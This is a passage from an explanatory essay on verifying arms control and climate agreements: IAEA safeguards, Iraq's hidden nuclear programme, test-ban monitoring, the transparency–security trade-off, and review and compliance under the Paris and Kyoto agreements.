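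To decide how much missing material is too much, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. It also estimates the conversion time, how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if all its other preparations were complete. The table shows values from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

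| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

An error of 80 kilograms at the large plutonium plant would therefore equal ten significant quantities, so the agency cannot rely on bookkeeping alone there. The conversion times, a practical version of Fearon's detection lag, determine how quickly inspectors need to notice a loss. Yearly visits would be far too infrequent for plutonium metal but could be reasonable for low-enriched uranium, which a state would still have to enrich further.

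Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these amounts as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses four kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore estimates that adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often. The agency is already short of money, so the choice of threshold is political and financial as well as technical.

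A state has several ways to fool an inspector who checks only its accounting records. The IAEA's glossary lists some, including replacing fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Inspectors can detect dummies by measuring items themselves. Seals on containers and cameras in storage halls show whether anyone has moved material since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

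Environmental swabs can reveal nuclear activities that the operator never declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium only to 4 per cent, a particle enriched to 60 per cent needs explaining. One particle does not prove a violation, because it might have arrived on second-hand equipment, but an operator trying to hide a violation would find it extremely difficult to remove every trace from a working plant.

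In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks in 191 states, verified more than 24,000 seals and ran nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. For 2024, the IAEA reported that it could draw conclusions for 175 of the 190 states under safeguards, but not for the other 15, which still had an old version of the simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material.

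### What Iraq hid next door

Iraq had been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year, and saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors could miss a weapons programme in the other buildings even if their findings about the ones they entered were correct.

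The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Even then, Iraq's declaration that April listed only nuclear material it had already reported. A Federation of American Scientists account describes how Iraqis buried equipment for enriching uranium, dug it up again and drove it from site to site. The second inspection team found the equipment at a military camp, where guards kept the inspectors out at the front gate while a convoy tried to leave by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

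Inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. The IAEA began work to close this gap in 1993, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which states can sign in addition to their existing safeguards agreements. A state with a protocol must declare much more, including its uranium mines, relevant research and manufacturing, and what each building on a nuclear site is for. Inspectors can ask to see any place on such a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site.

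A later IAEA article argues that with these powers, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. That is plausible, since the inspectors were already on the site. But Iraq also built an enrichment plant at another site, Tarmiya, and a right of access is of little use until inspectors know where to go. The article's broader case therefore depends on combining declarations with published information and tips from other governments.

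If a state has a protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. However, the protocol is voluntary, and 47 states had none in force in mid-2025, according to an IAEA report. A protocol also does not help if a state refuses to let inspectors in. By the time of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Iran had kept them out of its most sensitive sites for a year.

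### Listening for nuclear tests

Inspectors can do most of their checking of some activities from outside the country. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its International Monitoring System is designed to have 337 facilities around the world, most of which are already running. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 11 that detect sound in the oceans. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles or gases, with 16 laboratories to support them.

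The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first probably had a yield of less than one kiloton and took place while the network was still incomplete. Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear, so scientists also look for radioactive gases such as xenon. A station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan did so more than seven weeks after the 2013 test. The network found none after the 2009 test.

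North Korea announced its tests, so no one had to prove that they had happened. A very small explosion, or one in a large cavity that muffled the shock, would be harder to detect, and a government's denial would be harder to refute. The organisation that runs the monitoring network passes the data to its member states, which judge for themselves whether a test took place. The treaty would also allow inspectors to visit a suspected test site, but only after it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

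### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses the Tuwaitha problem. Besides routine inspections of declared sites, it allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under managed access, the host may cover equipment and restrict what inspectors see, but must make a reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

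No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that requests one publicly accuses another state and may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host had time to clean up, the request embarrasses the accuser and makes the host look innocent. The host may also demand an inspection in return. When evidence of chemical attacks in Syria emerged, governments relied on specially created investigations instead. New START avoided this difficulty by giving both sides a yearly quota of inspections, so inspecting a missile base did not imply an accusation.

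The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Members have agreed to exchange information every year, but many do not, and no international body checks what the others send. Microbes are also harder to account for than plutonium, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk.

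The Soviet Union was one of the first members of the Biological Weapons Convention, and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but the convention gave no one the right to inspect the site, and Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

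## How much certainty is enough, and what does it cost?

The United States objected that the biological weapons protocol would miss cheats and expose secrets. It is hard to fix both problems at once, because inspectors who are allowed into more buildings will catch more cheats but will also see more things unrelated to the treaty.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the transparency–security trade-off. A state can always dispel fears that it is cheating by letting its rival inspect, so they say those fears cannot be the whole explanation. But inspection can also make the state less secure, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

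### A floor and a ceiling

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may try to arm in secret. The other offers it concessions for not arming, and can respond to arming with sanctions, an arms race or war. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The discount factor, as before |
| λ | The chance that one period's effort to arm succeeds |
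| τ | The chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded |
| S | The surplus, or how much better off the two states together are with the deal than without it |
| k | The cost of one period's effort to arm |
| W | What the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons |
| V | What it would get if the deal collapsed before it had them |

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the prize, W − V, multiplied by the chance of winning it, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheat stands to lose. The surplus is the most the rival can offer as a reward for complying. The cheat loses that surplus if the effort succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the effort fails and the rival detects it.

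If δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05 and S is 1, the detection probability needed in each period depends on the prize.

| Prize (W − V) | Detection probability needed per period |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 72% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real state, and in the full model they cannot all vary independently. They show why a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a secret bomb changes the balance of power much more when the other side has none.

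If satellites and spies cannot detect cheating reliably enough, the state has to admit inspectors. Inspections raise τ, but they also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of openness, the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, and the inspected state expects this and refuses to open up that far. The temptation to cheat therefore sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the danger of exposure sets a maximum. If a state could safely accept only enough inspection to give a 50 per cent chance of detection, it could sign the deal with a prize of 4 but not the one with a prize of 8.

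In the model, if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The model also implies that a complying state may shut inspectors out to protect its position in a future war.

### Why Iraq kept inspectors out

Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme from inspectors before 1991. By 1996 it had suspended its work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though it planned to resume once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none.

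Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq also obstructed inspections to protect Saddam Hussein's regime. The United States was covertly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing weapons programmes, also guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

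This is good evidence that Saddam saw inspections as a personal threat. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, inspections would have satisfied Washington and prevented the war, which is harder to accept. Other scholars doubt that inspectors could ever have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group proved this after the invasion, at modest cost. But it worked under military occupation, which no government would accept as a treaty term. American leaders who already wanted Saddam gone might also have rejected such proof from inspectors.

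### Warships, satellites and a cereal factory

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, but spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships because they took years to build, usually in the open. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, largely because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it feared that France would then stop believing its promise of protection against Germany.

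American and Soviet officials knew about the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. A 1951 CIA estimate noted that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but reveal more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman report that American officials privately doubted they could have accepted such inspections either. In 1972 the two sides agreed on SALT I, which limited missile launchers without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites for the agreement, since they could count launchers but not the missiles themselves.

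Both sides reassessed the risk of being inspected while negotiating the INF Treaty, which did include inspections. The Reagan administration first demanded access anytime and anywhere. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. More seriously, it would have let them into plants with stealth and radar secrets, and Washington settled for narrower inspections, including the watch on the factory gate at Votkinsk. In Moscow, the chief of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the army but not change the balance of power.

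The three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off arose there only sometimes, and nobody knows how much of the spending it caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and other obstacles were often present. For example, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. The archives show that officials weighed certainty against secrecy, but they are weaker evidence of which inspections governments would have accepted, because American officials sometimes proposed inspections they did not want, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

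### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare them on two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

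Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into four groups. Some moved between groups over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (2 cases), such as long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects (16 cases), such as warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects (6 cases), such as nuclear technology | Worst prospects (5 cases), such as cyber weapons and recent drones |

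Nuclear technology is in the bottom-left group because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. Inspectors need close access, but they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft by inspecting a nuclear plant. When West Germany was negotiating over safeguards in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they did not raise wider military concerns.

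Satellites moved from the group best suited to arms control to the group least suited to it. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from armed ones, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle counted as an anti-satellite weapon, and three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed.

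Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the worst group, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. That fits their theory, but they classified the cases themselves and had only two cases for judging the best group. Their account of SALT I also differs from Coe and Vaynman's. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Later the missiles went into silos and the space rockets grew larger, so they became easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe say this had little to do with better satellites. The clearer distinction and the better satellites probably both helped, and one pair of negotiations cannot show which mattered more.

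### Three inspections or seven?

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometer readings did not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union said that each country's own means of detection were enough and that inspectors would be spies.

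The argument came down to how many inspections to allow each year. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 in 1960 and the Soviet Union countered with three, then withdrew the idea altogether in 1961. After the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev again offered two or three, which *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, calls a political concession. He believed he was accepting an American offer. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, explains that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed numbers with a Soviet minister without an interpreter. The Soviet side understood him to have said two to four, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

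In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. It had earlier insisted that any quota must rest on scientific facts, and seismology was improving. But the American delegate to the Geneva disarmament committee (ENDC) presented seven as a move towards the Soviet position. In April a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a new Western offer of about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

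An earlier article, the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, had estimated that unexplained tremors might prompt as many as 100 requests for inspections a year. Suppose that ten of 100 tremors are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random and recognise any test site they visit. Three inspections give a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven give 53 per cent. If only one tremor is a test, the chances are 3 and 7 per cent. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better. Seven inspections are clearly more informative than three, but whether the difference is worth having depends on how much a few secret tests would help the Soviet Union and how much the inspectors would learn about everything else, which seismology cannot measure. An article in War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government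 should accept.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty signed three weeks later banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The National Security Archive says the treaty helped the arms race continue by making underground tests routine. Compromising on five inspections might not have saved the wider ban, since the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. But Washington ended up with no inspections and no limit on underground tests, a large sacrifice to avoid the risk that a few small ones would go unnoticed.

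How much certainty a government needs also depends on what it believes about its rival. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval makes new ones more likely. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat sees no point in a deal. If a new leader or a scandal in the rival state lowers that to 60 per cent, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with strict inspections. A government that trusts its rival may not need a formal agreement until upheaval gives it doubts, and then light monitoring may be enough. Vaynman's example of a risky deal is the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed while each doubted the other's intentions. Her argument is about signing agreements, so a change of government can still endanger one already in force.

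### Soon enough to respond

American governments came to judge verification by whether it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Britain's Admiralty had reasoned similarly in 1932. It accepted that spies would miss a warship slightly over the permitted tonnage, but expected them to notice a large excess.

Timing can matter as much as the overall chance of detection. Suppose a secret programme would take 24 months to produce a dangerous force, and the other side would need 12 months to respond. Inspectors would have to detect the programme in the first 12 months to leave enough time. If they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing it each month, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding it within two years but only a 72 per cent chance of finding it in the first year. Spare weapons that the other side could deploy quickly would make the same inspections more useful,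 because later detection would still leave time to respond.

People disagree about which violations are significant. Coe and Vaynman trace much of the American argument over arms control to different estimates of how likely Soviet cheating was and how much it would matter. The standard also offers little guidance on violations that are small but deliberate. One undeclared missile hardly changes the military balance, but it shows that the declaration was false, and some governments will reasonably want to know what else is false.

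### When most alarms are false

Coe and Vaynman assume in their basic model that inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. They acknowledge that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the parties to an agreement are cheating, and that inspectors raise an alarm about 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the honest parties. Out of 1,000 parties, 20 are cheating. Inspectors raise alarms about 18 of them and about 49 of the 980 honest parties. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, are real.

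| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Inspectors catch 99% of cheats instead of 90% | 29% |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% | 65% |
| Half of the parties are cheating | 95% |

When cheating is rare, catching more cheats hardly makes an alarm more trustworthy, while reducing false alarms helps a great deal. The last row shows why two governments can disagree in good faith about the same alarm. One that thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not will treat the alarm as near proof, while one that thinks cheating is rare will want more evidence.

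The usual remedy is a second check. If inspectors repeat the check with an independent method of the same accuracy, and act only when both raise an alarm, 87 per cent of the alarms they act on are real. But they catch 81 per cent of cheats instead of 90, and they may need more access, which again risks exposing secrets. Iraq's obstruction was an alarm that badly needed a second check, because a state would keep inspectors out of a palace whether it was hiding weapons or protecting its leader.

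### Ways to reveal less

Managed access tries to allow more inspection while protecting the host's secrets. Hosts can cover equipment and restrict where and when inspectors may go. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 2015 Iran deal gave inspectors wide access to reactors and enrichment plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives useful for a bomb. They argue that Iran would have found fuller access too dangerous and that partial access could still be enough. However, covers and access restrictions can also hide violations. And sometimes inspectors need the same information the host wants to keep secret, as when checking military bases requires telling a rival where they are.

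An information barrier sits between a measuring instrument and the inspector, so the instrument might examine a warhead in detail but show only a green or red light. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. Both sides have to trust the equipment, but the host worries that it secretly records more than it shows, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. To reassure the host, the inspecting side may have to explain how its sensors work, which can reveal its own secrets. The Soviets complained even about CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, saying that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

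A neutral inspectorate could play a similar role by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. The CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows why a government might doubt the inspectorate's neutrality.

Unilateral monitoring avoids the trade-off because satellites can observe the same things with or without a treaty. It works best for objects that are large, slow to build and hard to disguise, which restricts what states can agree to limit. States can also respond by hiding more. A government that catches a violation this way may hesitate to publish its evidence, because the evidence could show the violator how it was caught.

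## What does climate reporting achieve without penalties?

Greenhouse gas figures reveal few military secrets, so the security concerns that kept inspectors out of Saddam's palaces rarely apply to climate reporting. Governments publish far more about their emissions than about their weapons. The 2015 Paris Agreement depends on this openness because it has no penalties. Each member must set its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and update it every five years. Members must also report on their targets, but the agreement does not oblige them to meet them.

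### How a country counts its emissions

No country measures all its emissions directly. Officials calculate them with methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, which every member has to use. The basic formula is

emissions = activity × emission factor.

Activity is the amount of whatever causes the emissions, such as tonnes of coal burned, and the emission factor is the gas released per unit. If a country has 100,000 dairy cows and each produces about 120 kilograms of methane a year, the herd emits about 12,000 tonnes. Over a century, a tonne of methane warms the planet about as much as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the herd counts as 336,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in the inventory.

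Countries with little data can use the IPCC's default factors, while others use national factors or detailed models. The formula works well for carbon dioxide from fuel, because governments tax and track fuel, but much less well for leaking gas wells, because nobody meters the leaks. An outsider can check the multiplication but cannot tell from the tables whether the factor is right.

### Britain's first report

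Every two years, members must submit a transparency report. It contains the inventory, an account of progress towards the target and, for rich countries, the climate aid they have given. The *UK first biennial transparency report*, for example, includes a commitment to spend £11.6 billion on such aid over five years. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024, and the United Kingdom (2024) filed its progress tables four days early.

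Each report then goes through technical expert review by a team of specialists. The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement builds, organises these teams. For the UK's review, eight specialists came to London and a ninth joined online, according to Toombs in *UK’s Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress*. They worked from 19 to 23 May 2025, and UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2025) came out that October. A country normally has two weeks to answer reviewers' questions and a month to comment on their draft. Developing countries that need longer can take three weeks to answer and three months to comment.

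Other governments then ask their own questions. This takes about four months, with written questions and answers followed by an in-person session, according to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American think tank (C2ES, 2025). The United Kingdom (2026) published its written answers on 3 June, and Toombs, a senior climate official, presented the report in Bonn the following week.

The process took almost 18 months from filing to questioning. Most of the lag came before filing, because the first reports contained data only up to 2022, as UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) notes. Britain had filed newer inventories in the meantime, but many developing countries do not produce one every year. A lag of three or four years would be dangerous in an arms treaty but does less harm here, because warming builds up over decades. However, the ministers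 responsible for a missed target may have left office before anyone asks about it.

### What reviewers may not judge

Reviewers check whether a report follows the rules and suggest improvements, but they have no mandate to say whether a country's target is ambitious enough. Some developing countries have targets that depend on foreign aid, and the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) tells reviewers not to judge whether enough aid arrived. The country decides that for itself. If it decides that the aid was not enough, reviewers assess progress towards the target only if the country asks them to. Many countries never specified what aid they needed.

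Reviewers mostly raise problems with how countries present their information. UNFCCC's *Proposed approaches for the BTR review issues* (2026) discusses tables that are missing and progress indicators that have no direct link to the target. A participant's slides, Transparency Partnership's *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), mention many small inconsistencies, some of which countries lack the data or money to fix. VTC News' *COP30 đánh dấu bước tiến lớn trong minh bạch khí hậu*, a Vietnamese news report, says that in the 2025 synthesis, 47 of 66 developing countries used looser reporting rules meant for those with limited capacity.

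A compliance committee of 12 experts deals with countries that do not file their reports. It describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive" in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). It can write to governments, invite them to talks and direct them to sources of help. It needs a country's consent to discuss a report that is badly inconsistent with the rules. As of July 2026, the committee had still not agreed on what counts as a "significant and persistent" inconsistency.

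The committee's most severe step so far has been to name countries. In July 2026, twelve countries had not answered any of its letters, and its members disagreed about whether to identify them. By October the list had shrunk to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, and the committee named all three in its annual report, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*. The prospect of being named may have prompted some of the others to reply, but so may the committee's reminders and offers of help.

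### The record so far

Around 90 countries filed their first biennial transparency report on time, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. Two months later, Pingault and Martius (2025) counted 105 in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*. The 90 countries that had still not filed were all outside the UNFCCC's list of industrialised countries. By October 2026, 137 countries had filed, covering about 85 per cent of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

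The poorest countries and small island states may choose whether to report. The figures below, from UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), count them separately.

| Stage of the first round | Reached by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filed a required report | 105 of 119 countries |
| Filed a voluntary report | 28 of 75 countries |
| Expert review held | 84 countries |
| Questioned by other governments | 49 of 194 members |

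Fourteen countries were more than 18 months late with a required report. The questioning of countries on their reports has fallen furthest behind. A record 37 countries took part in June 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026), and another 37 were due to do so in November. That would leave 108 for 2027, with the second round due to start at the end of that year. Money is also short, and the secretariat's plans for further expert reviews depend on extra funding.

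The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) shows that by 20 May, 38 members, nearly all of them industrialised, had filed new inventories, but no member had filed a full report. Azerbaijan presented one at the COP31 climate conference that November, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026).

The United States, which produces more than a tenth of the world's emissions, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, having already failed to submit its annual inventory in April 2025. It no longer has to report under the agreement, and other members cannot question it through the Paris process. Its departure also makes collective progress look worse. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) describes a UN estimate that current pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, down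 from 10 per cent in the previous year's estimate. The estimate fell partly because the American pledge was removed. The earlier figure also relied on guesses about pledges that countries had not yet made.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol did have a penalty. It gave industrialised countries emission allowances for 2008–2012. For each tonne a country emitted above its allowance, the enforcement branch of the protocol's compliance committee could deduct 1.3 tonnes from the country's allowance for the next period.

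The extra 0.3 tonnes deducted for each tonne of overshoot worked like interest on a loan, at about 5.4 per cent a year over five years. If cutting a tonne costs the same in both periods, a government with a yearly discount factor (δ) below about 0.95 would rather overshoot now and make the extra cuts later. It might never have to make them, because the deduction would come out of its next allowance, and it would have a next allowance only if it agreed to one.

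Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2011 they were nearly a fifth above that level. Members could leave with a year's notice, which Canada gave that December. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, so it never faced a deduction from its next emissions allowance. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period, so the enforcement branch had no later allowance to deduct from.

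The branch had more success correcting poor reporting. In April 2008 it barred Greece from international carbon trading because the Greek system for compiling inventories did not meet the rules. Greece fixed the system, and the branch readmitted the country that November. Unlike the deduction, this penalty took effect at once, and Greece could end it by meeting the rules. The branch closed its last case in September 2025 and has no more meetings planned, according to UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025).

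### Pledges in the laboratory

Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) instead tested pledge and review on 195 German students in groups of five. Each student had five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute each one. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group 5 cents.

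A group that contributed 50 chips or fewer was certain to suffer a "catastrophe" that cost each member €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the risk by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. An extra red chip therefore cost its owner €1 but was worth an average of 45 cents to each player, or €2.25 to the group. Each player did best by contributing nothing, even though the group as a whole gained most if everyone contributed everything.

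The players first chose a group target, then made individual pledges and contributed in two stages. Neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. In some groups, players also graded one another after the pledges, between the two contributions or at the end. They used the German school scale, where 1 is very good and 6 is insufficient. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

Review raised pledges in all three versions and targets in two of them, but had much less effect on contributions. Grading after the pledges or halfway through made no statistically significant difference to what players gave. The largest difference came with grading at the end, when contributions were 19 per cent higher than without review and the average risk of catastrophe was 62 per cent instead of 84. A difference that large would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time if grading had no effect (P =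 0.112). If the effect was real, the players must have been responding to the prospect of being graded, because the grades came too late to change anything.

There were only about ten groups in each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students playing once for a few euros also differ from governments that will meet again and are accountable to voters. Pledge and review has done better in other laboratory tests, especially when players could learn how cooperative the others were before risking anything. But free riders greatly weakened cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.7 players who gave little in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the 11 most successful groups. When some players gave little, others cut their own contributions. More transparency would not have helped those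 groups, because everyone could already see what each player gave.

### Checking inventories from the air

Scientists can check a country's emissions inventory by estimating its emissions from measurements of gas in the air. They start with a map of estimated emissions and use a weather model to calculate how much gas each sensor should detect. Then they adjust the map until the calculations match the measurements.

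Britain checks its emissions inventory against measurements from instruments on tall masts. For HFC-134a, a gas used in car air conditioning, the measurements indicated lower emissions than the inventory did, and officials revised their assumptions. Few other countries publish such comparisons regularly, and the Paris rules do not require them.

Methane inventories are often much too low. In 2023 a team led by Lu Shen analysed 22 months of data from TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite, and estimated that the world's methane emissions from oil and gas were about 30 per cent higher than the total countries had reported to the UN. The gap was larger than the margin of error, and most of it came from the United States, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan.

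Aircraft can find individual leaks. In 2024 a team led by Evan Sherwin used about a million aerial measurements of sites in six American oil and gas regions to estimate that emissions were roughly three times the government's figure. Fewer than 2 per cent of the sites produced at least half of the emissions. An emission factor based on a small sample of ordinary sites will miss most of these large leaks, so an inventory can be far too low even if everyone reported honestly.

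Carbon dioxide is harder to check from the air because plants and soils absorb and release more than ten times as much each year as people emit by burning fossil fuels. Fuel statistics are usually a better guide. Methane from neighbouring sources, such as a gas field and a wetland, is also hard to separate in satellite data, and satellites can measure little through cloud.

Even when a methane leak is clearly detected, it may not be repaired. The UN Environment Programme uses satellites to spot large leaks and alerts the governments and companies responsible. In 2024 it reported that only about 1 per cent of its alerts had received a substantive response. A year later the figure was about 12 per cent.

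### Is a record of failure worth having?

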